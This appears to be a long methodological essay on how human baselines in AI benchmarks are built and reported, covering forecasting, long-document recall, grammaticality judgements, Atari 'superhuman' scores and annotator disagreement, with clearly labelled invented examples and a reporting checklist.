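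The optimal score also helps to identify luck. Individual win rates ranged from about 37% to 77%, but even a perfect player would win 77 or more of 100 games only about one time in thirty, so the top human score must owe something to luck.

People had about 36 seconds per game, including the time for up to 15 presses, and might have interpreted the evidence better with more time. Their screen also prevented them from pressing unavailable buttons, while models could choose one and waste a turn. Guiomar and colleagues therefore advise against comparing people and models on invalid choices.

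The game avoids the difficulties of the probability scale because players only choose a button. But it works only when the researcher knows the true probabilities. Nobody can calculate the best possible forecast of an election, so forecasting studies have to use imperfect references such as the market price.

### A recommended protocol

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a model estimates the probabilities of events in the next two months more accurately than educated adults with brief training. The test uses 200 new questions on varied topics, with clear rules for deciding the answers. The people and the model forecast on the same day, and both can search the web. Either both see market prices or neither does. The researcher excludes people who use AI.

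Participants first get an hour of training in probability, then answer about 200 quiz questions, with feedback after every 50. The answer box accepts any whole percentage from 1 to 99 and repeats the answer in words, such as "you expect this to happen in 20 of 100 similar cases". Repeating the answer catches some confusion about the scale, and excluding 0 and 100 prevents infinite losses. The model must answer within the same range.

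The model writes its probability as an answer, as people do. The researcher doesn't infer it from the probability the model assigns to the word "yes", because that number can reflect which answer is best rather than how likely the event is, a distinction Wagner and Abend draw.

To determine pay, the researcher picks one question at random for each participant and uses the answer to set that person's chance of winning a fixed prize. Participants do not win anything for ranking above others. The researcher tells participants that honest answers give them the best chance of winning, and they can ask for the formula.

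Everyone also answers 40 questions about bags of balls, where the true probability is known. The researcher scores each answer by its distance from the true probability, so the score doesn't depend on which ball is drawn. If people do well here but badly on the forecasts, trouble using the probability scale isn't the main reason for their poor forecasts. If their answers are too close to 50% even here, their forecast scores probably understate what they know.

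The main result compares the average person's Brier score with that of a single answer from the model. The researcher separately compares the people's median with the median of several answers from the model, and reports log loss and calibration for both the people and the model. If the difference in Brier score varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error over 200 questions is 0.15/√200, or about 0.011, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.02 either way. That is just precise enough to detect a gap as large as the one between the public and the superforecasters in 2024. With only 30 questions, the interval would extend more than 0.05 either way, and a finding of "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence that the people and the model perform equally well.

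## Worked case: recalling a long document

In the forecasting protocol, people and the model start from the same questions and can search the same web, but tests on long documents are rarely this even. The model usually has the full text in its context window, while the people may have finished the book a week earlier, or may have the file open and 15 minutes to find the right page. Researchers report both kinds of score as human performance, although the first depends on memory and the second on searching.

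### Three reading conditions

A researcher can test readers closed-book after days or weeks, closed-book as soon as they finish reading, or open-book with a search function. Closed-book readers answer from memory, so a longer delay gives them more time to forget. Each condition has a rough counterpart for models.

| People | Nearest model condition | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book after a delay | The model met the text only in training and answers without it | Training may repeat a text many times, while most people read a novel once |
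| Closed-book at once | The model reads the text, keeps short notes and answers from the notes alone | The model selects what to write down, while people can't select what they forget |
| Open-book with search | The model has the text in its context window, or can search it | The model processes the whole text, while people look at a few pages |

Access to a text can make up for a lack of expertise. *Quasar* (2017), a pair of question sets, tested an experienced programmer on software questions and a trivia enthusiast on trivia, both closed-book. One to three non-experts per set answered with a search engine over relevant text. On the software questions, the programmer got 46.8% right and the non-experts 50.0%. On trivia, the expert scored 60.4 and the non-experts 60.6 on a 100-point measure of how closely an answer's words match the correct ones. These figures are rough because so few people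 took part, but they show how expert knowledge and the ability to search a text can produce about the same "human level".

A model's score also depends on how it gets the text. *VELD-QA* (2026) gave nine models questions about long documents, with either every page or three pages selected by a search program. Having every page clearly helped only three of the nine, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and by no more than about 4 points. Five did worse, one by 13 points. Even the best models scored 2 to 5 points higher when they received exactly the pages that held the answer. A report should therefore state what the model received as precisely as what the people received.

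### Which passage came first

The delayed closed-book condition is hard to arrange because few people will read a whole book for an experiment. The Sequence Order Recall Task avoided this problem by testing Goodreads members who had just read *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* for their own reasons. They judged which of two passages from the book came first.

The 2024 version, in *Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order Recall Tasks*, collected 1,570 judgements from 155 people, an average of 7.5 days after they finished the book. Guessing gives 50%. People got 64% right with 50-word passages and 56% with 20-word passages. They were clearly better than chance only when the passages were more than about 4,000 words apart. They reached 76% with 50-word passages more than 25,000 words apart.

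The researchers gave models access to the text in three ways:

- **In the context window.** With an excerpt of up to 2,500 words that contained both passages, most models got at least 77% right and the best got 95%. With excerpts of 10,000 or 20,000 words, the best model fell to 79%, and another fell from 89% to 56%.
- **Through a search program.** When a program supplied the two chunks of text most similar to the question, models got between 55% and 67%. The chunks did not necessarily arrive in the order of the book, which is like handing a reader two loose pages without page numbers.
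- **In training only.** Two models trained further on the books and then answered without the text. They stayed close to chance.

People therefore did better than models in the condition nearest to their own, but worse than most models that had a short excerpt in context. However, the trained models were at a disadvantage because they learned the books in separate 5,000-word chunks labelled only with the title, so only the story itself indicated their order. A person who read the chapters in random order would also struggle.

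For the 2026 version, Pink and colleagues used 990 judgements from 97 people, all on 50-word passages. They gave the complete novel to two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. On the same 296 pairs, people and both models did better the further apart the passages were. The smaller model did not differ significantly from people at any distance. The larger model did better than people on passages 16,000 to 24,000 words apart.

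This doesn't show that the smaller model and the readers were equally accurate. If the pairs fell evenly into five ranges of distance, each range would have about 60 answers from the model and 200 from people. At 70% accuracy, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.21/60 + 0.21/200), or 6.7 percentage points, so a true gap of less than about 13 points would probably go undetected.

The two human scores may not be independent either. Both papers describe the same recruitment method, pool of 540 passage pairs and inclusion rules, so some or all of the 97 readers may be among the original 155.

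The models also got help with the answer format. In 2024, the researchers tried 12 wordings of the instructions on each model and kept the one that worked best. They always asked which passage came first, because open models failed when asked which came last, even when given the text. In 2026, they gave the models each pair in both orders and combined the answers, which cancels any bias toward answering "A". Such help is reasonable for a claim about ability, but people should get equivalent help, such as practice pairs with feedback.

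### Who answered, and how long after reading

The readers had chosen a detective novel, finished it, joined a site for people who like books and volunteered for a survey for a chance to win a bookshop gift card, so they probably remember novels better than the average adult. The researchers also kept only people who answered at least three of four plot questions correctly. This removed people who had never read the book, but it also raised the score by removing people who had read it and forgotten it. On the other hand, the readers had no reason to memorise the order of scenes, and people who expected a test might have done better.

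The delay varied by reader, up to 30 days, so the average score depends on when they replied. Suppose readers get 68% right in the first week and 56% after that. If two thirds of them reply in the first week, the average is 64%. If only one third do, it is 60%, although nobody's memory is worse.

Counting the delay from the date a reader finished also understates it for much of the book. Someone who took three weeks to read a novel read its opening three weeks before its ending. Readers also chose when to reply, so comparing early and late replies wouldn't show how fast people forget. Those who still volunteer after four weeks may be the ones who remember the book best.

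Each person judged only about ten pairs, because repeated retrieval can interfere with memory. That is sensible for estimating a group average, but ten pairs are too few to identify the best reader or place a model at a percentile.

### Why similar curves do not show similar memory

People and the Llama models both order passages more accurately when the passages are further apart. Almost any imprecise record of position would produce this pattern, so it doesn't show that they remember the novel in the same way. Suppose a reader recalls where each passage stood with an error whose standard deviation is 30,000 words. The errors for two passages combine to give a standard deviation of √2 × 30,000, or about 42,000 words. The reader will then correctly order passages 5,000 words apart about 55% of the time, and passages 30,000 words apart about 76% of the time. The calculation is the same whether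 the error comes from a fading memory of the plot or a blurred signal inside a neural network.

To test whether the models relied on the plot, Pink and colleagues shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences, which destroys the story. The models did about as well as before. They then traced much of the ability to a single attention head, a component through which a model draws on earlier text. This head recovers roughly where a passage appeared, and removing its position signal reduced accuracy to near chance.

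Pink and colleagues suggest that human memory may also work by recovering a sense of when something happened. But readers could instead work out the order of events by reasoning, for example that a murder comes before its investigation, and the human data fit both explanations. The shuffled novel could help separate them, but few people would read it, so a shuffled text of a few thousand words would be more practical.

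### Testing people as soon as the text disappears

Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) ran the immediate closed-book condition in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*. They gave 50 people on Prolific ten memory tasks in a session of up to an hour, for a flat $20. The tasks included repeating digits, judging whether a word had appeared before, and memorising a small map or a set of crafting recipes. In two of the reading tasks, people had three minutes to read a passage of about 600 words, which disappeared before they answered ten questions. That is 200 words a minute, enough for roughly one reading, so slow readers may have lost points because of their reading speed as well as their memory.

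Nine models did the same tasks with the material still in their context windows and scored close to the maximum. Every model repeated sequences of up to 20 digits perfectly, while people had an average digit span of 6.88. These people had no special training; one man reached 79 digits with it. The performance gap is large, but only the models could still consult the digits.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether models can imitate human forgetting, so they needed a measure of how alike two sets of scores are. They used the Wasserstein distance,

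W = ∫ |F(t) − G(t)| dt,

where F(t) is the share of people who score t or less and G(t) is the same share for the model. With equal numbers of scores on each side, the calculation is simple: sort both lists, pair them off from lowest to highest and average the gaps. If five people have spans of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 and a model gets 7 every time, the averages are identical, but the distance is (2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2)/5 = 1.2 digits. The measure therefore detects that people vary and the model doesn't.

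The researchers calculated likeness by dividing the distance by the range of possible scores and subtracting the result from 1, so a likeness of 1 means identical distributions. For digit span, if the range is 20 digits, a model that always scores 20 is 13.12 digits from the human average of 6.88, which gives a likeness of about 0.34.

Telling the models to act like a human participant did not change their digit-span scores. Reminding them that people have limited memories made a few models more human-like on that task, but made GPT-5.4 less human-like on another. Showing GPT-5.4 the full responses of five real participants helped only when those responses came from the same task.

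A more reliable method was to take the material away. The researchers let each model store up to four labelled notes, because psychologists estimate that working memory holds about four chunks of information. The model read the material, wrote its notes and then answered from them alone. On digit span, this raised the likeness of one small model by 0.61. On factual passages, it raised likeness by 0.29 for Llama 3 8B but not at all for Claude Opus 4.6. One likely reason is that a note can be a whole summary, so a capable model can fit much of a 600-word passage into four of them.

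Even models with human-like scores made different mistakes from people. When people got a sequence wrong, their answer had the right number of digits 55% of the time. Models reminded of human limits gave the right number of digits in 87% of their wrong answers, typically with a digit or two wrong in the middle. Models with the four-note store often left off the end of the sequence. The distance measure doesn't capture these differences because it compares only how many digits people and models could recall.

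For now, such imitations can't replace human readers in a baseline. In a further experiment, 100 people read versions of short biographies and answered questions from memory. The best imitation was about 65% accurate at picking the version people remembered better, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Readers who can look things up

Open-book scores vary even more. In *NovelQA*, Wang, Ning and colleagues (2024) asked students with a background in English literature 100 questions about five novels they had already read. The students scored 90 when they wrote their own answers and 97 when they chose from four options. They wrote their answers first, so the higher score may partly reflect a second attempt at the same questions.

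The paper doesn't state whether the participants had the books at hand, but they probably did. In a similar test, readers took up to two or three hours per novel. With 20 questions per novel, that allows six to nine minutes per question, which is a long time to spend remembering. The set also includes questions that few people could answer from memory, such as how many times one character kisses another or which chapter contains a sentence with a given meaning.

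GPT-4 scored 46.9% on written answers and 71.8% on multiple choice, far below the students. The novels and their questions averaged over 200,000 tokens, but GPT-4's context window held 128,000, so the researchers cut off the ends of the longer books. Without any of the text, GPT-4 still got 60.9% on multiple choice because it had learned about many of these novels in training. Its 71.8% therefore reflects both what it learned in training and what it read in the test, where some of the text was missing.

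The experts in *LongBench v2* also had a searchable copy but scored only 53.7% on 503 four-option questions. (The paper's conclusion gives 50.1%, but that is GPT-4o's score.) OpenAI's o1-preview scored 57.7%, and the paper describes it as surpassing human experts. The documents were mostly unfamiliar to the experts and had a median length of 54,000 words, which would take over three and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. The experts could give up on a question after 15 minutes, and they did so on 8% of the questions. Counting those as random guesses would add 2 points to the human score, half of o1-preview's lead.

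The 15-minute rule is only part of the explanation. The median time was under 10 minutes for most types of question. On questions that each covered several academic papers, experts took a median of 6.1 minutes and got 22% right, slightly below chance. They earned a flat 25 yuan per question, so they had little financial reason to keep reading.

The experts also helped select the questions. If one of them answered correctly within three minutes, the question went back to its writer for revision, which removed many of the experts' quick successes. A separate filter removed questions that three fast models all got right. The 4-point gap between people and o1-preview therefore depends partly on which filter was stricter. Experts scored 100% on the questions labelled easy and 25.1% on those labelled hard, but the labels depended partly on whether the same experts had solved the questions within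 ten minutes.

If a test is changed after people have taken it, their score may no longer apply. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports models' results on all 503 questions of *LongBench v2* and on a filtered set of 416. The filter removed 40% of the questions about code and none of those about long dialogues. Experts had found the dialogues much easier than the code, so their 53.7% score on the full set doesn't apply to the smaller one.

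*AirQA* (2025), a set of questions about AI research papers, also required people to find the documents. Three students with expertise in AI could search the internet for up to 20 minutes per question and averaged 56.6% on 98 questions. All three reported trouble identifying the right papers. Their score is close to that of the *LongBench v2* experts, but much of the difficulty lay in finding the papers, which those experts did not have to do.

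### How the condition sets the human level

| Human baseline | What people had | Guessing gives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order task, 50-word passages | Memory, up to 30 days after reading | 50% | 64% |
| *LongBench v2*, order of events in novels | Searchable text; could give up after 15 minutes | 25% | 75% |
| *LongBench v2*, all questions | Searchable text; could give up after 15 minutes | 25% | 53.7% |
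| *AirQA* | Internet search; 20-minute limit | Varies | 56.6% |
| *NovelQA*, multiple choice | A novel they had read, probably at hand | 25% | 97% |

The questions differ as well as the conditions, so we can't tell from the table exactly how much the conditions matter. The closest comparison is between the top two rows, both about the order of events in a novel. If we rescale the scores so that chance is 0% and a perfect score is 100%, readers working from memory get (64 − 50)/50 = 28% and those with the text get (75 − 25)/75 = 67%. The second figure is imprecise because it comes from only 20 questions.

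On the order task, people scored 64% without the book. A reader with a searchable copy of the novel could look up both passages and score close to 100%. The Llama models, which had the book, match or slightly exceed people without it but would do much worse than people with it.

### A recommended design

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a model answers questions about long documents better than educated adults do, and whether any advantage comes from memory or from having the text. The researcher commissions six unpublished documents that neither the adults nor the model has seen. Each is about 20,000 words long and takes around 80 minutes to read. The researcher writes 40 four-option questions on each document, fixes them before testing either side, and doesn't drop any because people or the model found them easy.

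The researcher recruits 120 adults and randomly assigns 20 to each document. They read their document in a supervised room, at their own pace, knowing that questions will follow. Half of them answer from memory straight away. The other half return seven days later, answer 20 questions from memory and then answer the other 20 with a searchable copy. Half of this group gets the two sets of questions in the opposite order. The researcher uses a pilot to set a time limit that few people reach, and records how long people spend and what they search for.

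Another group answers without reading the document, which shows how many questions people can answer from general knowledge. The model answers under four matching conditions: without the text, after training on it, from notes of limited length, and with the full text in its context window. The training keeps each document's text in order, so the model has a chance to learn the sequence of events.

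Using several documents matters more than adding readers. Suppose each document has 40 questions, and the standard deviation is 12 points across readers' scores, 20 points across question difficulty, and 6 points across documents' average scores. With 60 readers spread over six documents, the standard error is √(12²/60 + 20²/240 + 6²/6), or 3.2 points. If all 60 read the same document, it is √(12²/60 + 20²/40 + 6²), or 7 points. Adding readers does not fix this problem for a baseline that uses a single novel, like the order task's.

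The results might look like this (the data are invented):

| People | Score | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never read the document | 31% | Never had the text | 33% |
| From memory after seven days | 58% | After training on the text | 41% |
| From memory at once | 71% | From its own notes | 76% |
| With a searchable copy | 94% | With the full text in context | 91% |

When people and the model both have the text, their scores are too close to separate. When both must rely on what they learned earlier, people are 17 points ahead. A headline reporting that the model scored 91% and people 58% would be accurate, but it would compare a model that has the text with people who read it a week ago. The relevant human baseline is 94% for an employer whose staff always have the file open, and 58% for a teacher who wants to know what students will remember next week.

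## How to judge a published human baseline

A reader would spot the problem with the 91% and 58% figures only if the researchers had described how they tested each side. The checks below help find such problems in a published comparison. Their order matters because sample size is relevant only if the researchers tested people.

### Check that someone tested people

A human baseline is suspect when a paper gives a human score, or claims what people would do, without basing it on any participants. The human perplexity of 12 was one such score. Unsupported claims about human behaviour are harder to notice because they often come without a number.

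In 2022, Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick tested whether language models could tell if one sentence followed from another. Some instructions described this task correctly, some misleadingly asked for a different one, such as judging whether the text was a positive review, and some were irrelevant remarks about zoning or soup stock. Webson and Pavlick assumed that people would do much better with the correct instructions than with the other two kinds. The models did about equally well with all three, which cast doubt on whether they understood instructions as people do.

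Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, then tested the assumption on people. They collected 597 responses on MTurk and excluded 93 people who had rushed. Each participant answered one yes-or-no test item, then four control items that checked whether they could do the tasks at all. Nobody received feedback, and the main comparison used only each participant's first item, so people couldn't infer from earlier items what the researchers wanted.

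For the misleading instructions, the researchers chose sentences for which the question on the screen and the original task had opposite answers. In one passage, male rabbits were called bucks and female rabbits does. Participants had to say whether it shared many words with "A female rabbit is called a buck". The answer was yes, but the sentence doesn't follow from the passage, so a participant's answer showed which task they had done.

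People mostly followed the misleading instructions. When the question was whether two texts had the same meaning, they answered it and so scored 0% on the original task. T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100% and two other models scored 60%, so these models had mostly ignored the question. But both people and models ignored irrelevant instructions. After a remark about Middle English grammar, people scored 79% on the original task and the four models scored between 67% and 83%.

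This removed half of the original argument, because people also did well despite irrelevant instructions. They may do so less often on other tasks, since the yes and no buttons here make it fairly easy to guess that the question is whether one sentence follows from another. The models still differed from people in doing well despite misleading instructions, although GPT-4 followed such instructions more often than the other models did.

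The result also depends on people getting no feedback. In a small pilot study, students answered 32 items each, and some were told after every answer whether it was right for the original task. One student, whose instructions asked about paraphrases, soon worked out the original task from the feedback, but another, whose instructions asked about grammar, stayed confused. With so few students, the pilot shows only that reactions can vary, but this still makes "people follow instructions" too simple a baseline.

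### Check what each side had to do

If people did take part, the next step is to compare the two procedures. A difference in the question, answer options or scoring may explain a difference in the results. A dispute about grammar shows how much such differences can matter.

*Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) asked three OpenAI models whether 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, were grammatically correct, and repeated each sentence ten times. The models were right 57% of the time and said yes 75% of the time, and none did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. They also often changed their answer when a sentence was repeated. The 80 human participants were much more accurate on the ungrammatical sentences and more consistent. The paper concluded that the results challenged claims of human-like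 language ability in these models.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that this tested whether a model could answer questions about grammar, which takes more than knowing the grammar. They instead wrote a second version of each sentence, changing only the relevant grammatical feature, and checked whether the model gave the grammatical version a higher probability. Models were right nearly every time, except on sentences with several nested clauses. People had also done badly on those, getting 47% correct.

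Hu and colleagues also found that the original study had tested people and models differently. People had pressed one of two keys, while the models had replied freely and the researchers had classified their replies. When Hu and colleagues gave four models the prompt that people had seen, the bias towards yes disappeared in three of them. The two older models, davinci2 and davinci3, still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people.

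Leivada, Günther and Dentella, who did the original study, made three objections to Hu and colleagues' new test in *Reply to Hu et al* (2024). The new test compared sentences in pairs, while people had judged them one at a time. Fewer than half of its sentences came from the original study. And Hu and colleagues had counted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as correct because it contained the letter C, though no one would accept that answer from a person.

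Leivada and colleagues then looked for a probability cut-off that would separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones without pairing them. The best cut-off classified only 58% to 60% correctly, about the same as the models' accuracy in the original study.

In a follow-up, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, argued that nobody should expect such a cut-off to work. A sentence's probability depends on how likely anyone is to express its message, as well as on its grammar. Roughly,

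log P(sentence) = log P(message) + d log e,

where d is the number of grammatical errors and e is the factor by which each error reduces the probability. Suppose e is 1/1,000, and the model gives "He went to the store himself" a probability of one in a million. The ungrammatical "He went to the store herself" then gets one in a billion. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical, but few people write about anyone called Cordelia, so it might get only one in 100 billion. Any cut-off that accepts the sentence about Cordelia also accepts the ungrammatical one. Comparing each sentence with its own faulty version avoids the problem, because the message is the same.

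The researchers tested this on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. On the English sets, models gave the grammatical sentence the better score in about 80% of pairs. When the researchers mixed all the sentences together, no scoring method they tried gave a random grammatical sentence a better score than a random ungrammatical one more than 75% of the time. Chance is 50% on both measures.

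This explains well why the cut-off fails, but it doesn't settle what counts as a fair test. Leivada and colleagues think that if models need a second sentence for comparison, they already differ from people, who can judge one sentence alone. The 2025 paper defends using tests that suit people and models separately. The disagreement is again about whether a fair test gives both identical materials or an equal chance.

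The human data don't fully support either position. Each participant in the original study saw ten sentences of one grammatical type, five grammatical and five ungrammatical, ten times each, so they could compare the two kinds as they went along, and their accuracy improved with repetition. Some of their apparent errors may reflect real differences in usage. For example, 43% accepted "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the answer key marked as ungrammatical.

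The results support three narrow claims, but not the broader claim that models have human-like grammar. The models in the first study were worse than people at answering questions about grammar. Two of those models still gave higher probabilities to the grammatical sentence in most matched pairs. Newer models answered the questions better than people did, although the sentences had been online for some time and may have been in their training data.

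It helps to test both people and models with several answer formats. Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024), in *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, tested ChatGPT on 148 grammatical phenomena for which human judgements already existed. The model rated sentences against a reference sentence, rated them on a seven-point scale, and chose the better of two. If a gap between people and a model appears in only one format, the format is probably part of the cause.

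### Check whom "human level" refers to

A human score can come from a sound experiment and still have a misleading label. The warning sign is the phrase "human level" with no description of the people or their practice at the task. If the paper describes them, replacing "human" with that description often makes the claim sound much less impressive.

The classic case is a set of Atari video games from the 1970s and 1980s. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained a program called DQN to play them and compared it with professional games testers who had practised each game only briefly. Other researchers adopted the testers' results as a standard scale, the human-normalised score:

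score = 100% × (program − random play)/(testers − random play).

In *Breakout*, for example, random play earns 1.7 points and the testers averaged 30.5. A program that earns 59.3 points therefore scores 200%. Researchers commonly described anything above 100% as superhuman.

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, put the world records for 58 games on a scale where the published human baseline is 100%, and the median record was 4,400%. Rainbow, one of the best programs of its time, had a median of about 200%, so it seemed to play twice as well as people. When the researchers set the world record as 100% instead, Rainbow's median fell to 4.2%, and it beat the record in only two games.

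Some players took hours to set the records, while researchers usually stopped the programs after 30 minutes. In games where a good player hardly ever dies, the score mostly depends on how long they play. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore retested Rainbow under stricter rules, with and without the 30-minute limit. Removing the limit raised Rainbow's median score only from 2.6% to 2.8% and the number of records it beat from one to three, so the limit explains very little of the typical gap.

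Practice probably explains much more of the gap between the testers and the record holders, as it did in the chimpanzee dispute. Rainbow also had more practice than the testers. It trained on 200 million frames per game, which is about 926 hours of play at 60 frames a second.

The old scale measures a program against testers with little practice, while the new one measures it against the best player on record. Neither compares it with a typical experienced player. Luck probably contributed to some of the records, as it can to any best score. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) nevertheless recommended using world records to judge claims of superhuman play, which makes sense if "superhuman" means better than any person.

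These results are too old to show what current programs can do, but researchers still use the testers' scores. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) uses them to put results from different games on one scale, which is harmless because any fixed reference would work. It calls them "professional-human" scores, whereas Toromanoff and colleagues call the same numbers a "beginner" baseline. Both labels are defensible because the testers were professional game testers who were new to these games.

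### Check whether people agree on the answers

Scoring people against an answer key can count a difference of opinion as an error. This may have happened if a paper reports a low human score but not how often people agreed with each other, especially if the task involves feelings, style or categories.

*HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) measured human performance on tests for embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a program can find texts with similar meanings. People can't produce such lists, so the researchers had them do the tasks the lists are meant to help with, such as sorting texts into groups or rating how similar two sentences are. Across 16 datasets, people averaged 77.6 out of 100 and the best of 13 models averaged 80.1.

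People asked to choose the emotion expressed in a short message matched one dataset's answer key only 45.8% of the time. But the annotators agreed with each other on only 52.1% of the messages, with a kappa of 0.39, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. In one message, someone felt like a "noob" for having to laugh at customers' bad jokes, which a reader could reasonably call sadness or anger.

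An invented example shows how this limits the human score. Suppose 60% of readers would label a message as sad, 30% as angry and 10% as surprised, and the answer key records the choice of one random reader. Another random reader matches the key with a probability of

0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46%.

A model that always gives readers' most common answer matches the reference label 60% of the time. It beats the average reader by 14 points without being any better at recognizing emotions. The pooled answer of a large group of readers would also score 60%, so the model would have no lead over the group.

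El Assadi and colleagues conclude that models often seem superhuman on the tasks where people agree least. The most extreme case is grouping scientific papers by subject, where the two annotators agreed no more than by chance. People scored 49.2 and the best model scored 84.6. The researchers take the disagreement as evidence that the task is ambiguous, since many papers belong to several fields.

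Unclear instructions could also produce this disagreement. The annotators had to make up their own groups, and the original datasets often came with little guidance. One person could sensibly sort the papers by method and another could sort the same papers by application. The researchers could test this explanation by showing new annotators a few correctly sorted papers and measuring agreement again. If agreement rises sharply, the original disagreement was mostly due to poor instructions.

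The sample was also very small. The annotators were three men aged 20 to 35, all co-authors of the paper and experienced in language technology. The English tasks had two annotators each and the other tasks had only one, so there is no way to measure agreement on those. One of the best human results is 95% on the sentiment of Arabic texts, compared with 77.5% for the best model. If that was 38 correct answers out of 40, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 99%, and this range does not account for variation between annotators.

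For these reasons, the overall result of 77.6 to 80.1 is weak evidence about whether models surpass people. The models' advantage is more convincing on ranking search results by relevance, where annotators agreed well and the best model scored 96.4 to their 87.2 in English. High agreement makes differences of opinion a less likely explanation for the gap, though it doesn't prove that the answer key is right.

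### What a report must state

Readers can apply these checks only if researchers publish enough detail. Kang and colleagues found that just one of the 101 papers they reviewed gave a time limit for its human participants, and just one gave the screen resolution.

Kang and colleagues also compared their own results with three published human scores. On Winoground, a set of image questions, the published score was 89.5% and theirs was 87.5% when people could read the question first and look for as long as they liked. On V*, another set, the published score was 98.95% and theirs was 60.6%. A model that scored 80% on V* would be far below the published baseline and far above theirs. They used a sample of the questions with fewer answer options, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but fewer options should have made the test easier. The most likely explanation for the gap is that V* asks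 about small details and their participants couldn't zoom in.

Existing checklists cover only part of what readers need. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) compared 22 concerns about evaluation with the checklists of two major organisations in AI research, ACL and NeurIPS. Both checklists include items on participants' instructions and pay, but 14 of the 22 concerns have no specific item in either. *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers human baselines in more detail. It calls for developers to report any differences between the human and AI tests, and to justify using a different summary measure for each. Developers without a human baseline have to explain why one wouldn't be appropriate or feasible.

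The table lists what a report should state, with an invented example. In the example, a paper claims that a language model is "superhuman at dating historical texts". Crowd workers and the model read 200 newspaper paragraphs from the twentieth century and named the decade of each. The workers averaged 34% and the model scored 52%, while random guessing would score 10%.

| Item | What a report should state | What the invented paper states |
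|---|---|---|
| Population | Who took part, how researchers recruited them, relevant experience | 15 US crowd workers |
| Exclusions | Rules, when the researchers set them, results with and without | Three people removed for scoring below 20% |
| Instructions | Full text for both sides, including examples | Ten dated examples for the model; nothing about the workers |
| Practice | Amount, feedback, learning curve | No practice; workers saw the right answer after each guess |
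| Pay | Base pay, bonuses and their conditions | $6 each |
| Time | Limits, time taken, how many people ran out | 30 seconds per paragraph |
| Interface | What people saw and how they answered | Nothing |
| Tools | What each side could consult, and how researchers enforced it | Nothing |
| Item sample | Source, selection, chance that either side had seen the items | Random paragraphs from a public online archive |
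| Pooling | Whether each score is an average, a best score or a vote | Average worker; most common of 20 model answers |
| Uncertainty | Confidence interval covering both people and items | Nothing |
| Raw data | Every answer, with its time and order | All answers, including those of excluded workers |

### Rewriting the claim

The paper has many problems, but readers can correct several of them using its raw data. The first is that it compares a pooled score for the model (52%) with an unpooled score for the workers (34%). A single answer from the model is right 47% of the time, which puts it 13 points ahead of a single worker instead of 18. A vote among the 12 remaining workers is right 43% of the time, 9 points below the model's pooled score.

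The next step is to estimate the uncertainty in the 13-point gap. Suppose the 12 workers' scores have a standard deviation of 7 points, and the gap between the model and the workers has a standard deviation of 45 points across the 200 paragraphs. The standard error of the average gap is then √(7²/12 + 45²/200), or about 3.8 points. With 12 people, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.2 standard errors either way, from about 5 to 21 points. The model's lead over these workers is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

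Practice makes a bigger difference. Each worker saw the paragraphs in a different random order, so differences in difficulty shouldn't explain their progress. They averaged 26% on their first 50 paragraphs, then 32%, 37% and 41% on the next three sets of 50. On the last 50, they were 6 points behind a single model answer. Scores on only 50 paragraphs vary more between people, with a standard deviation of about 9 points, so the interval for that gap runs from about −3 to 15 points. The workers may have caught up, and they were still improving.

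The three people the researchers excluded averaged 16%, and including them would lower the human average from 34% to about 30%. Excluding them made the model's lead look smaller, so the researchers can't have done it to help their claim.

No calculation can fix the remaining problems. The model may have seen the archive's paragraphs and their dates in training. Workers may have searched for the paragraphs online, though 30 seconds leaves little time for that. Flat pay gave workers no financial reason to try hard, and they weren't recruited for their knowledge of old newspapers.

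A version of the claim that the evidence supports would be:

> The model, giving one answer per paragraph, named the right decade for 47% of 200 newspaper paragraphs. Twelve US crowd workers with no previous practice averaged 34%, after three low scorers were excluded (difference 13 points, 95% confidence interval 5 to 21). On their last 50 paragraphs, the workers averaged 41% and were still improving. The paragraphs came from a public archive, so the model may have seen them in training.

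To claim that people can't match the model, the researchers would have to train people until they stopped improving, pay them for correct answers and use paragraphs that have never been online. To call the model superhuman, they would also have to test archivists and press historians, who have had years of practice at a similar task.
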